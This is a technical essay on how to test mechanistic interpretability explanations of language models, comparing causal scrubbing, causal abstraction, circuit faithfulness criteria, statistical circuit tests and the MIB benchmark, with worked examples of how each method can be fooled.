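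A form can also favour the explanations that fit it. Contributors who must list named heads with one role each could describe the IOI circuit well, but they would struggle to describe the many small, partly cancelling heuristics that Greenblatt found behind "is" and "was". A contributor with a result like that needs to be able to change ℰ, the class of admissible explanations, instead of forcing the result into a list of heads.

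## Testing a whole hypothesis with causal scrubbing

A record like the one for head 9.9 covers one component and one intervention. An explanation made of 26 heads allows thousands of interventions, and a contributor who chooses which to run may unintentionally pick the ones their explanation passes. Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research published in 2022, largely removes that choice. A program uses the hypothesis to work out which activations should be interchangeable, swaps them all in the same run, and measures how much of the model's behaviour remains.

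### How the test works

The contributor first writes the hypothesis in three parts:

- **G**, a graph of the network's actual computation. Each node is a computation, such as one attention head, and arrows show which outputs feed into which computations.
- **I**, a smaller graph whose nodes a person can understand, such as "are there as many opening parentheses as closing ones?"
- **c**, a mapping that matches each node of I to a node of G.

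The mapping specifies which node of the network carries which piece of information, but not how to read that information from the node's activation. According to the hypothesis, any part of G without a match in I is irrelevant to the behaviour.

Two kinds of swap follow. If a node of I has the same value on two inputs, the matching activations should be interchangeable between those inputs. If a component has no match in I, its activation can come from any input at all. The program uses both kinds:

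1. Draw a reference input at random and note its correct answer.
2. Look at the components that feed the network's output. For each component with a match in I, draw a new input on which the matching node has the same value as on the reference input. For the unmatched components, draw any input.
3. Recompute each matched component's activation by repeating step 2 on the components that feed it, with its new input as the reference. Continue back to the start of the network.
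4. Compute the output from these assembled activations and score it against the correct answer for the original reference input.
5. Repeat many times and average the loss, a number that is higher when predictions are worse.

The output therefore comes from pieces of many inputs. If the hypothesis is right, they are equivalent to the reference input in every respect that matters, so the average loss should barely change.

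*Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, a longer draft by the same team (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues), explains why the method replaces activations with ones from other inputs instead of with zeros or averages. It describes a hypothetical network that normally relies on modules M1 and M2 but falls back on M3 when M2 is inactive. Setting M2 to zero triggers the fallback, so M2 appears not to matter. Replacing M2's activation with one from another input doesn't trigger the fallback, so performance drops. The backup heads in the IOI circuit suggest that such fallbacks also occur in real networks.

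The usual score is the percentage of loss recovered:

loss recovered = 100% × (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_original)

L_original is the loss of the untouched network and corresponds to 100%. L_random is the loss after shuffling the network's outputs among the inputs, so that each output is unrelated to its input, and corresponds to 0%. Scores can fall outside this range. Chan and colleagues warn that the percentage isn't very meaningful as a fraction, and they use it to compare hypotheses.

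### A worked example

Suppose a tiny network sounds an alarm when either of two sensors is on. Component A reports sensor 1 and component B reports sensor 2. All four combinations of readings are equally common. A contributor wrongly claims that both components report sensor 1.

Under this claim, B's activation can come from any input with the same sensor 1 reading, even if the sensor 2 reading differs. After the swap, B's activation indicates "on" half the time, regardless of what sensor 2 shows.

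| Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Correct answer | Chance of error after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Silence | 50%, when B reports "on" |
| Off | On | Alarm | 50%, when B reports "off" |
| On | Off | Alarm | 0%, because A sets off the alarm |
| On | On | Alarm | 0%, because A sets off the alarm |

The scrubbed network is wrong 25% of the time, while the original is never wrong. If we shuffle the original outputs, the output and the correct answer are each "alarm" three quarters of the time, so they disagree in 2 × ¾ × ¼ = 37.5% of cases. The claim's score is (37.5 − 25) / (37.5 − 0) = 33%. If the contributor changes the claim to say that B reports sensor 2, we can replace B's activation only with one from an input that has the same sensor 2 reading, so the errors disappear and the score rises to 100%.

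Simple ablation would not have exposed the mistake. Disabling either component harms the alarm, which is consistent with the false claim that both report sensor 1. Chan and colleagues note that ablations generally test which components matter, not what information each one processes.

### Redwood's results on two small models

Redwood used the method to study induction heads, which predict "B" after "A B … A", in a language model with two layers and no MLPs. An attention head sets its weights by comparing a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, and the information it copies is called the value. In the textbook account, the query is just the current token, "A", the key at the position of "B" records that the previous token was "A", and the value is "B".

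On web text where induction was likely to help, this account recovered only 35% of the loss. The researchers then let information reach the head through additional pathways, and the score rose to 86%. Shlegeris concluded that induction heads are not the simple circuit many people had claimed. But each added pathway also reduces the number of swaps the program can make, which tends to raise the score even if no one understands what the pathway does.

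The other model was a three-layer transformer, with two heads per layer, that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. A string is balanced if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and, reading from right to left, the opening ones never outnumber the closing ones. The team's first hypothesis was that heads 1.0 and 2.0 check the count, head 2.1 checks the order, and the network outputs "balanced" if both checks pass. This hypothesis scored 88%.

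However, head 2.0 also treated strings that began with a closing parenthesis as unbalanced, even when the counts matched. Adding this detail raised the score to 93%. The researchers then added claims about where the heads get their information.

| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.0003 | 100% | 99.99% |
| 1.0 and 2.0 check the count, 2.1 checks the order | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
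| 1.0 and 2.0 also check the first parenthesis | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| As above, with the source of 1.0 and 2.0's information | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| As above, but with the source of 2.1's information instead | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| As above, with the sources for all three heads | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Shuffled outputs | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

The most detailed hypothesis had the lowest score. It explains more of the computation than the 93% version, but it also permits more swaps, so each inaccuracy lowers the score more. A project that ranked these hypotheses by score alone would favour contributors who submitted less detailed ones.

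### How a false hypothesis can pass

An extreme case is the claim that the network as a whole computes whether a string is balanced. The program can then swap outputs only between strings with the same correct answer, so the claim scores 100% even though it explains nothing. Redwood Research gives examples of false hypotheses that pass, and attributes this to a lack of specificity. These hypotheses omitted a correlation, either between two activations or between an activation and a feature of the input, and including it would have lowered the score.

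As a remedy, Redwood proposed letting an adversary make the hypothesis more specific in whatever way changes the scrubbed behaviour most. In a shared project, another contributor could take this role. If the added detail sharply lowers the score, the original author has left out something that matters.

The choice of data can also conceal an error. In the alarm example, suppose both sensors always agree, so that the only inputs are "both off" and "both on". Any two inputs that match on sensor 1 then also match on sensor 2, so the false claim that B reports sensor 1 scores 100%. Similarly, most of the parenthesis strings that passed the count check also began with an opening parenthesis, so the incomplete first hypothesis still scored 88%, and the researchers couldn't tell from that score that a check was missing. The method also can't test a hypothesis that depends on a property only one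 input has, because there is no other input to swap in.

Averaging the loss can also hide errors. Suppose the original network has a loss of 0.2 on one sentence and 0.8 on another, and scrubbing reverses the two. The average is 0.5 both times, so the hypothesis scores 100% although it gets both sentences wrong. *interpretability science*, a later critique, discusses this kind of cancellation. Comparing losses input by input would reveal it. Chan and colleagues had considered comparing the full distribution of losses but preferred the average, because a stricter comparison would require contributors to explain noise, such as the behaviour of a network with random weights. Their objection is stronger if the goal is to explain why a model performs well than if the goal is to explain its mistakes.

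A more technical loophole is that contributors may replace G with any graph that gives the same result on every input in the data. This lets them, for instance, split a layer's output into a part that matters and a remainder. But G normally includes the loss calculation, so if a network has zero loss on every input, a contributor could replace the whole graph with one that always outputs zero, and any hypothesis about it would pass. Chan and colleagues call this freedom to rewrite one of the method's biggest theoretical problems. Someone still has to judge whether the rewritten graph resembles the network.

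Even without these problems, more than one explanation could get a perfect score, because the program tests only whether certain inputs are interchangeable at each node, and different explanations can imply the same swaps.

### What a low score means

Low scores are hard to interpret too. A few months after publication, one of the method's authors said their biggest regret was having thought they understood the scores. They would have been inclined to call an explanation that scored 95% basically correct. With lower scores, they could not tell whether an explanation was mostly right with minor omissions or too incomplete to be useful.

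In the parentheses model, head 2.1 checks up to 40 positions, and the program drew each position's activation from a different string. One misleading activation can be enough to make the head signal a fault. If the team's description held at 99% of positions, at least one of 40 independent draws would be misleading 33% of the time (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). An early version of this part of the hypothesis scored 77%, and the scrubbed network did especially badly on balanced strings. An early reader of Redwood's post worried that the test was too strict about what counts as a genuine circuit, and this example somewhat supports that worry.

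The 0% reference point, by contrast, makes scores look better. About 26% of the test strings were balanced. Giving every string a 26% chance of being balanced would produce a loss of 0.573, much lower than the most detailed hypothesis's 1.22. If that guess were the zero point, the hypothesis would score about −113% instead of 72%. Redwood's researchers acknowledged the comparison but thought the explanation was still meaningful, because the scrubbed network makes confident predictions and its confident mistakes add heavily to the loss. Accuracy somewhat supports their view, since the scrubbed network was right 82% of the time, while always answering "unbalanced" would be right 74% of the time.

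*interpretability science* argues that a single number needs a reference for comparison. Redwood made such a comparison for the hypothesis that heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information from head 0.0, which scored 88%. When the researchers replaced head 0.0's contribution with its output on a random string, the score was still 84%. The evidence for head 0.0's role is therefore the four-point difference, and contributors who reported only the 88% would make their claim look much better supported than it was.

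The author who had regrets wanted to judge explanations by what people could do with them, such as constructing inputs that fool the model or telling apart two mechanisms it uses. Researchers would still use causal scrubbing to improve an explanation, just as developers train language models to predict text but judge them largely by other abilities. That seems a reasonable use of the score, but a shared project would then need a further test for every claim.

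Detailed hypotheses also take longer to test. The program visits a node once for every path from it to the output, so in the worst case the running time grows exponentially with the size of the graph I. If the graph had ten layers of two nodes each, and every node fed both nodes in the next layer, there would be about a thousand paths. Redwood knew of the problem and had tried several times to fix it.

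### Comparison with causal abstraction

Causal scrubbing only makes swaps that should leave behaviour unchanged. Causal abstraction also makes swaps that should change behaviour, and checks whether the change matches the prediction. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives the general theory. A high-level algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the algorithm's variables have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the network.

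The basic experiment is an interchange intervention. The researcher patches one component's activation from a source input into a run on a base input, makes the same swap on the matching variable in the algorithm, and compares the two outputs. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these experiments in which the outputs agree:

IIA = 𝔼[ 1 if the network's output equals the algorithm's output, otherwise 0 ]

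IIA is an average over a chosen distribution of interventions. If the base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing, and IIA is the rate at which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task about two pairs of shapes. The correct answer is "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. The algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. Suppose the base input is two pentagons followed by a triangle and a square. Only the first pair matches, so the answer is "false". In the source input, the second pair is two triangles. Copying the result "the second pair matches" from the source to the base should change the answer to "true". The researchers built a network by hand to follow this algorithm. Copying the values of the corresponding neurons changed the network's answer to "true", and its output matched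 the algorithm's on every intervention of this type.

#### Errors that each method catches

Interchange interventions can expose a false claim about the alarm network that causal scrubbing misses. Suppose again that the sensors always agree in the data, and a contributor correctly says what A and B report but claims that the alarm needs both to be on. Causal scrubbing gives this false claim 100%, because the permitted swaps never make A and B disagree. An interchange intervention can make them disagree by copying A's activation from "both on" into a run on "both off". The claim predicts silence, but the network sounds the alarm. Across all pairs of base and source inputs, the IIA for swaps of A is 50%.

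The difference arises, Geiger and colleagues explain, because causal scrubbing uses the high-level algorithm only to choose which inputs to draw from, and never intervenes on the algorithm to predict a new output. A reader of Redwood's post suggested adding interventions that ought to change behaviour. Redwood replied that these might put the network in a state it never enters in normal use, so a correct explanation could fail the test. The same objection applies to the alarm. If the sensors never disagree in practice, the network's response to a disagreement may be an accident of training, and a contributor could fairly say their claim didn't cover it.

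Causal scrubbing is better than interchange interventions at exposing omissions. A contributor who has found only component A can write an algorithm in which the alarm depends on A and on sensor 2, without specifying how the second reading reaches the output. Interchange interventions on A then agree with the algorithm every time. If the same contributor submits A as the complete mechanism, causal scrubbing treats B as irrelevant and replaces its activation at random, and the claim scores 33%. Both results are reasonable, because the first test supports a claim about A and the second rejects the claim that nothing else matters.

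| Error in the claim | Causal scrubbing | Interchange interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong information assigned to a component | Caught if the data separate the true and claimed information | Caught if a swap leads to different predicted and actual outputs |
| A necessary component left out | Usually caught, since unmatched components get random activations | Can go unnoticed if every swap concerns a different component |
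| Right information, wrong rule for combining it | Can go unnoticed | Caught if a swap separates the two rules |
| Errors that cancel on average | Can go unnoticed | Counted, since each wrong answer is a mismatch |

IIA counts only whether answers agree, so a swap that reduces the network's confidence from 99% to 51% may not affect the score. It also depends on how the researcher matches variables to components, and a sufficiently flexible matching method can produce high accuracy for the wrong reasons. The theory doesn't set a passing score either, since Geiger and colleagues allow any cutoff for calling an algorithm an approximate abstraction. They also mention an alternative measure that reports the largest discrepancy instead of the average, which may be more informative for a project where rare failures matter.

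It's unclear how often the choice of method would change whether a hypothesis is accepted. One researcher developing a related approach first described the two methods as implementations of the same idea. They later gave more weight to the differences, but still thought it plausible that the methods would mostly accept and reject the same hypotheses.

### Use since 2022

In a later review of Redwood's post, Shlegeris still thought the score was the most reasonable available measure of how much of a behaviour an explanation covers, but he thought that little research had followed from it. Redwood had used the method on the IOI circuit, with results he called mediocre, and abandoned interpretability a few months later. Shlegeris no longer considered measuring faithfulness very important, because he doubted that anyone could produce faithful explanations of realistic models. Another commenter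 replied that there had been some follow-up. One example is ACDC, an algorithm that searches for circuits automatically. One of its creators said that causal scrubbing had inspired it, but that projects usually use ACDC to suggest a hypothesis and causal scrubbing to test it.

The evidence from 2025 suggests more theoretical interest in causal abstraction than in causal scrubbing. Geiger and colleagues treat interchange interventions as central to mechanistic interpretability and include causal scrubbing in their framework as one method among many, alongside activation patching and steering. Their work doesn't show how many groups run either test, and there is little evidence on either method for 2026.

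### What a stranger needs to run it

Someone with the model, the data, the loss function and the three parts of the hypothesis can calculate a causal-scrubbing score without finding the explanation plausible or knowing who wrote it. A little evidence suggests that the published description is enough to implement the algorithm. A member of the team advised people to implement it from scratch, because Redwood's software was probably more trouble than it was worth. One reader built a basic version over a weekend and reported that it seemed to work on the single example they had tried.

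The contributor has the harder job of turning an informal account into graphs. Chan and colleagues found that this took effort but exposed choices they might not otherwise have noticed. For instance, if four components are irrelevant, the program could take all four activations from one random input or each from a different one. Separate draws break more of the correlations between components, so they make the hypothesis stricter. By default, Chan and colleagues use one random input for all the irrelevant components that feed the same node. Two contributors who both write "these four heads don't matter" could get different scores if they chose differently, but anyone who has the full formal hypotheses can see which choice each contributor made.

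## Scoring a circuit for faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Causal scrubbing requires a contributor to state what each component computes, and often nobody knows that yet. A search algorithm such as ACDC returns a list of components and connections without a description of what each one does. Researchers usually judge such a list by ablating everything outside it and measuring how well the model still performs the task. Wang and colleagues based three criteria for the IOI circuit on this idea.

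### The three criteria

In the formulas below, M is the full model and C is the circuit. F(C) is the average logit difference when researchers ablate everything outside C, and C \ K is the circuit with a set of components K removed.

- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| should be small, so that the circuit alone performs about as well as the model.
- **Completeness:** |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small for every subset K of C. The circuit and the model should still match after both lose the same components.
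- **Minimality:** for every component v in C, there should be some set K of other components in C for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large. Each component must make a difference in at least one situation.

Suppose a model has four heads, P, Q, R and S. P adds 1 to the logit difference. Q and R are redundant, so they add 3 whether one or both are working. S adds nothing. The full model's logit difference is therefore 4.

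| Circuit | Faithfulness gap | Worst incompleteness | Minimality score of its weakest head |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q | 0 | 3 | 1 (P) |
| P, Q, R | 0 | 0 | 1 (P) |
| P, Q, R, S | 0 | 0 | 0 (S) |

All three circuits are perfectly faithful, but the smallest fails the completeness test because it lacks the backup head, R. If we remove Q from both the circuit and the model, the circuit falls to 1 while the model stays at 4, because R takes over. The minimality test identifies the useless head in the largest circuit. K is in the formula because a backup can hide a head's contribution. In the circuit P, Q, R, removing Q alone changes nothing, so Q looks unnecessary, but if we remove R first, removing Q causes a drop of 3.

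In 2022, the IOI circuit's average logit difference was 0.46 below the model's 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance. Completeness was harder to check because the circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues sampled these in three ways. Random subsets and whole groups of heads, such as all the Name Movers, gave small incompleteness scores. A greedy search, which repeatedly added the head that made the score worst, found sets that scored up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers couldn't interpret them. To test minimality, they removed each head after first removing some set of other heads. For at least one such set, removing the head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value.

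Wang and colleagues would have reported a complete circuit if they had stopped after the first two kinds of sampling. An incompleteness score therefore means little unless the contributor also reports how thoroughly they searched for bad cases.

### How cancelling effects hide a poor circuit

Faithfulness compares two averages, so errors can cancel, as they can in causal scrubbing. Suppose a different model has three heads. A adds 3 to the logit difference, B adds 2 and N subtracts 2, for a total of 3. A contributor who has found only A will report a perfectly faithful circuit.

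The circuit also passes the completeness test. The circuit's only subsets are the empty set and A. With nothing removed, the circuit and the model both score 3. With A removed, both score 0, because B and N cancel. The circuit is minimal, since removing A lowers the score by 3. So it passes all three criteria even though it leaves out two thirds of the heads. The completeness formula removes components only from inside the circuit, so B and N are always both present or both absent. Ablating B alone in the full model would lower the score from 3 to 1.

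Niels and Iván, who criticised the criteria in a post written during a 2023–24 training programme, make a similar point about unnecessary components. In their example, node A does the whole task, while two other nodes always output +1 and −1. Removing only one of these two ruins the output, so the circuit with all three nodes counts as minimal, but A alone also passes all three criteria. Merging the +1 and −1 nodes into one produces a useless node, so the larger circuit is no longer minimal. Two contributors who divide the same network differently could therefore disagree about whether a circuit contains anything unnecessary.

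They also point out that faithfulness is the case of completeness where K is empty, so an unfaithful circuit is also incomplete, even if its only fault is an extra component. For example, the circuit made of A and −1 is incomplete, and a contributor can make it "complete" by removing −1.

This problem also arises outside toy models, since the IOI circuit contains some heads that raise the logit difference and others that lower it. Wang and colleagues also scored a simpler circuit that left out the Negative Name Movers, the backup heads and some others. On faithfulness alone, the simpler circuit is better, missing the model's score by only 0.1 compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. Leaving out the heads that lower the logit difference probably offset other omissions. On random subsets, the simpler circuit was much less complete than the full one, although under greedy search the two did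 about equally badly.

### How much the experimental set-up matters

Even for a fixed circuit, F(C) depends on how researchers ablate the rest of the model. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same ablation method. They describe each method by six choices. The table shows the choices made in the IOI and ACDC studies.

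| Choice | Options | IOI study | ACDC study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the parts | Layers, heads, neurons or learned features | Heads | Heads and MLP layers |
| What to ablate | Nodes, edges or whole paths from input to output | Nodes | Edges |
| Replacement value | Zero, noise, an average or another input's activation | Average | Another input's activation |
| Token positions | All, or only those outside the claim | Only those outside the claim | All |
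| Direction | Damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one | Damage | Damage |
| Which set to change | The circuit or everything else | Everything else | Everything else |

Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes what only one of them receives. A circuit made of edges can therefore get quite different scores depending on whether a researcher ablates nodes or edges.

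#### Three circuits re-examined

For the IOI circuit, Miller and colleagues found that ablating edges instead of nodes raised the scores substantially. When they ablated edges at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score was well above 100%, meaning that the circuit's output favored "Mary" over "John" more strongly than the full model's did. They consider this set-up the closest match to the original hypothesis. Scores fell when they ablated at every token position. Scores also fell when they replaced averages with activations from other sentences, although this drop was not statistically significant for edges.

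The score also rose steadily with the number of sentences used to compute the average activations, and it was higher when the giver's name came first ("When John and Mary…") than when the recipient's did. A more recent paper, *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), reports a similar pattern for circuits that an algorithm found in GPT-2. A circuit found using only sentences with the recipient first scored −0.12 on those sentences and 0.20 on sentences with the giver first. Three other circuits in the comparison also did better when the giver came first.

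The result can also depend on whether we average or divide first. In the earlier example of a circuit that contains only head A, suppose B and N cancel on average but not on each sentence, so that the full model scores 5 on half of the sentences and 1 on the other half, while the circuit always scores 3. If we average first, as Wang and colleagues did, the circuit recovers 3/3 = 100%. If we divide first, it recovers 60% on half of the sentences and 300% on the rest, for an average of 180%. Miller and colleagues found that dividing first also gave the IOI circuit substantially higher scores.

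They found wide variation between individual sentences. The middle half of the scores spread over as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent, which can happen when the full model's own logit difference is close to zero. The IOI circuit matches the model well on average but poorly on many single sentences. (A later section covers worst-case inputs.)

The other two circuits were also sensitive to the method. The Docstring circuit, in a four-layer model, predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function. With edge ablation, it scored much higher when the replacement values were averages than when they came from other inputs. Restricting the circuit to the token positions its discoverers had named also changed the score greatly, which suggests that important computation happens at other positions.

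The Sports Players circuit helps the model Pythia-2.8B recall whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. The circuit's accuracy was 0% when the replacement activations came from a prompt about another athlete. But that athlete always played a different sport, so the replacements carried information about a wrong answer. Replacing the whole model's activations with averages gave roughly 33%, the rate for random guessing among three sports. The circuit's discoverers only wanted to find where the model recalls the fact, so the 0% doesn't refute their claim.

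#### The ablation partly defines the task

Miller and colleagues think that some methodological choices have a correct answer. If a claim is about edges, researchers should ablate edges, and if it names token positions, they should test those positions. But Miller and colleagues argue that there is often no correct replacement value, because each value gives the circuit a different problem to solve.

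Miller and colleagues show that the correct circuit depends on the ablation method, using a tiny transformer that was compiled from a program instead of trained. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of tokens so far that are "x". One edge carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Replacing that edge's activation with its value on another input changes nothing, which implies that the edge isn't part of the circuit, but setting it to zero removes the position information the model needs, which implies that it is. The ACDC study had tested three search algorithms against the circuit implied by zero ablation, although all three used or approximated replacement from other inputs. None of them fully recovered that circuit. When Miller and colleagues instead tested the algorithms against the circuit implied by replacement from other inputs,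 and made them all work with edges, each recovered it perfectly.

The same applies to IOI. Averages preserve the signal that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to choose between the names. With zeros, it also has to produce that signal. If one team reports 60% with zeros and another reports 90% with averages, the second circuit may be no better than the first, because its task was easier. We can't convert one score into the other without re-running the experiment.

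### Turning the criteria into statistical tests

A standard method would make scores comparable, but contributors would still have to decide whether a gap of 0.46 is good. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) replaces this judgement with statistical tests. Each test rejects a null hypothesis only if the data would be very unlikely if that hypothesis were true. The paper sets the significance level at 5%, so a true null hypothesis is rejected at most one time in 20.

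#### Three strict tests

**Equivalence** compares the circuit with the model on each input. If the two are equally good, each should win about half the time. With s as the score on the task, the null hypothesis is

|P( s(C) > s(M) ) − ½| < 0.1

A circuit passes if the data don't contradict this, so it should beat the model on roughly 40% to 60% of inputs.

To test **independence**, researchers ablate the circuit and keep the rest of the model. If the circuit performs the whole task, the remainder's score on an input shouldn't help predict the full model's score on it. The null hypothesis is that the two scores are statistically independent. The researchers measure how strongly the scores are related, then shuffle one set many times and check whether the real relationship is stronger than the shuffled ones. Again, a circuit passes if they can't reject the null hypothesis.

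The **minimality** test compares each edge in the circuit with edges that don't matter. To create these, the researchers add a random path to the circuit, then remove one of the new edges and record how much the score changes. They repeat this at least 1,000 times. The null hypothesis for each real edge is that removing it changes the score more than removing a random edge does, at least 90% of the time. If they reject this for any edge, the circuit fails. They use a stricter threshold for rejecting it when a circuit has many edges, because otherwise some edges would fail by chance.

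#### Two flexible tests

The **sufficiency** test compares the circuit's faithfulness with that of 100 random circuits. The null hypothesis is that the circuit beats fewer than 90% of random circuits. The circuit must beat at least 96 of the 100 for researchers to reject this hypothesis at the 5% level. They can make the test harder to pass by using larger random circuits.

The **partial necessity** test compares the damage from removing the circuit with the damage from removing a random circuit. The null hypothesis is that removing the circuit does more damage at most 90% of the time. A circuit passes either of these tests if the researchers reject the null hypothesis.

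#### Which circuits passed

Shi and colleagues tested two circuits in compiled models and four that people had found in trained models. The compiled circuits passed all three strict tests, as they should. The table gives the results for the other four. "Greater-than" is the GPT-2 circuit for completing "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17".

| Test | Induction | IOI | Greater-than | Docstring |
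|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence (share of inputs where the circuit wins) | Fail (3%) | Fail (24%) | Fail (7%) | Fail (10%) |
| Independence | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Minimality | Pass | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| Sufficiency (size of random circuits it beats, as a share of the model) | 30% | 90% | 90% | 30% |
| Necessity, against random circuits from outside it | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
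| Necessity, against random circuits from the whole model | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The Docstring entry for minimality is unclear because the paper contradicts itself. The main results report the circuit as minimal, but the appendix lists only the induction and compiled circuits as passing and describes more than half of the Docstring circuit's edges as insignificant.

The published circuits are clearly better than random ones, but they are neither exact nor minimal. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the Greater-than circuit's edges, and about 20% of the IOI circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness. This doesn't contradict the 2022 minimality result for IOI, because the two tests were different. Wang and colleagues looked for any situation in which a head mattered, while Shi and colleagues removed single edges from an otherwise intact circuit, where a backup can compensate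 for the loss.

In tests of necessity for IOI and Greater-than, removing the whole model oddly did less damage than removing the circuit alone. This happened when replacement activations came from altered prompts, but not when they were zeros. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality.

The strict tests for equivalence and independence have a weakness that would matter more in a shared project. A contributor passes them by failing to find a difference, which is easiest with little data. If a circuit outperforms the model on 2 of 10 sentences, the paper's formula gives a p-value of about 0.18, so the circuit passes the equivalence test. If it outperforms the model on 24 of 100, it fails decisively. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often these two tests miss a real difference. A project could fix the equivalence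 test by reversing the null hypothesis, so that contributors have to show that the circuit and the model are close. Otherwise it should at least set a minimum sample size.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) fixes most of the experimental choices in advance by giving all contributors the same models, prompts and replacement inputs. Contributors can practise on public data, but to get an official score they upload their results, and the benchmark's software evaluates them on a private test set. For IOI, the private sentences use names and objects that don't appear in the public ones.

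The four main tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters. There are two tracks, each with a public leaderboard.

#### Circuit localisation

This track scores methods for finding circuits. For each circuit, it calculates

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

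where m is the logit difference and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. Subtracting the fully ablated score makes this different from the IOI study's percentage. If the model scores 3.5, the circuit 2.8 and the fully ablated model −3.5, the older formula gives 2.8/3.5 = 80% and this one gives 6.3/7 = 90%.

A method usually ranks all the edges, and someone then has to decide how many to keep. To stop this cutoff from affecting the comparison, Mueller and colleagues score circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and calculate two areas:

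CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk, for k from 0 to 1

Here k is the share of edges in the circuit Cₖ. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well circuits perform the task, so higher is better. The integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) measures how far circuits depart from the model in either direction, so 0 is best. Mueller and colleagues introduced both because earlier studies had used "faithfulness" both for the goal of finding the components that help and for the goal of finding all the components that matter, including harmful ones.

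Suppose two methods produce these invented values of f, with straight lines between them:

| | 0% of edges | 10% | 50% | 100% | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1 | 1.08 | 0.23 |
| Method 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Method 1 adds harmful components later, so its circuit with half of the model's edges outperforms the full model. It scores better on CPR, but Method 2 scores better on CMD. A contributor who wants to explain the model's mistakes as well as its successes should use CMD.

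Both areas give little weight to small circuits. Sizes up to 5% of the edges make up only 5% of the range, so a method whose circuits reached just half of the model's performance at those sizes would add 0.025 to its CMD. People can usually understand only small circuits, so contributors should also report f at the size they plan to explain. CMD allows fewer cancellations than the original faithfulness score because an excess at one size can't offset a shortfall at another. But f is a ratio of averages, so errors on different sentences can still cancel.

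EAP-IG-inputs was the best overall method in the original results. It uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each edge, instead of patching edges one by one. On IOI in GPT-2, its CMD was 0.03, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. Exact patching of each edge scored 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5, another small model. The researchers suggest they may have used too few examples for this slow method. They also note that the effects of single edges don't always predict what happens when many are ablated together. Circuits made of whole nodes did badly, partly because MIB counts each node as all of its outgoing edges, which makes these circuits large.

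#### Causal variable localisation

Contributors to this track claim that a particular part of the network stores a particular variable, such as whether an addition involves carrying a one. The benchmark tests the claim with interchange interventions. For example, 17 + 25 involves carrying a one, while 30 + 47 does not. If the claim is right, copying the "carry" features from 30 + 47 into 17 + 25 should change the model's answer from 42 to 32. For most tasks, the score is interchange-intervention accuracy.

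The strongest baseline was distributed alignment search, which learns directions in activation space by training on the proposed algorithm. Features from sparse autoencoders, a popular way to break activations into interpretable parts, were no better than the network's neurons. No method found convincing evidence of a carry variable. Distributed alignment search averaged 54% for Llama, and the results for the smaller Gemma-2 were at chance. The model may not use such a variable, or may store it in a form that these methods can't detect.

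#### The 2025 shared task

Later in 2025, a workshop held a competition on the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports eight methods from three teams for circuits and two methods from one team for causal variables. Combining several methods worked well for circuits, as did discarding edges whose estimated effect changed sign across samples of the data. There was no clear winner, because the best method depended on the metric. Success on one model was also a poor guide to success on another. For example, one method had a CMD of 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 but 0.57 on the same task in Qwen-2.5.

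More flexible ways of extracting features considerably raised the scores for causal variables. On Llama, the average score for identifying a city's country rose from 58% to 70%. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough extractor may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model, so these gains need further checks.

MIB shows that independent contributors can get comparable scores without trusting one another's experiments. But its circuit leaderboard ranks only methods for finding circuits. Submissions are sets of components with no account of what they do, so a contributor can't use the leaderboard to test whether head 9.9 copies names. Some differences in ranking may also be due to chance, since the private test set for the colour questions has only 50 examples.

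### Settings that contributors need to fix in common

Contributors to a shared project would have to agree on the following settings to compare individual circuits. The right-hand column gives one possible set of choices for IOI.

| Setting | Example for IOI |
|---|---|
| Model and parts | GPT-2 small, released weights, divided into heads and MLP layers |
| Prompts | 1,000 sentences, half with the giver named first, including those the model gets wrong |
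| Replacement inputs | One fixed sentence with three unrelated names for each prompt |
| What to ablate | Every edge outside the circuit, at all token positions |
| Replacement value | The activation from the paired sentence |
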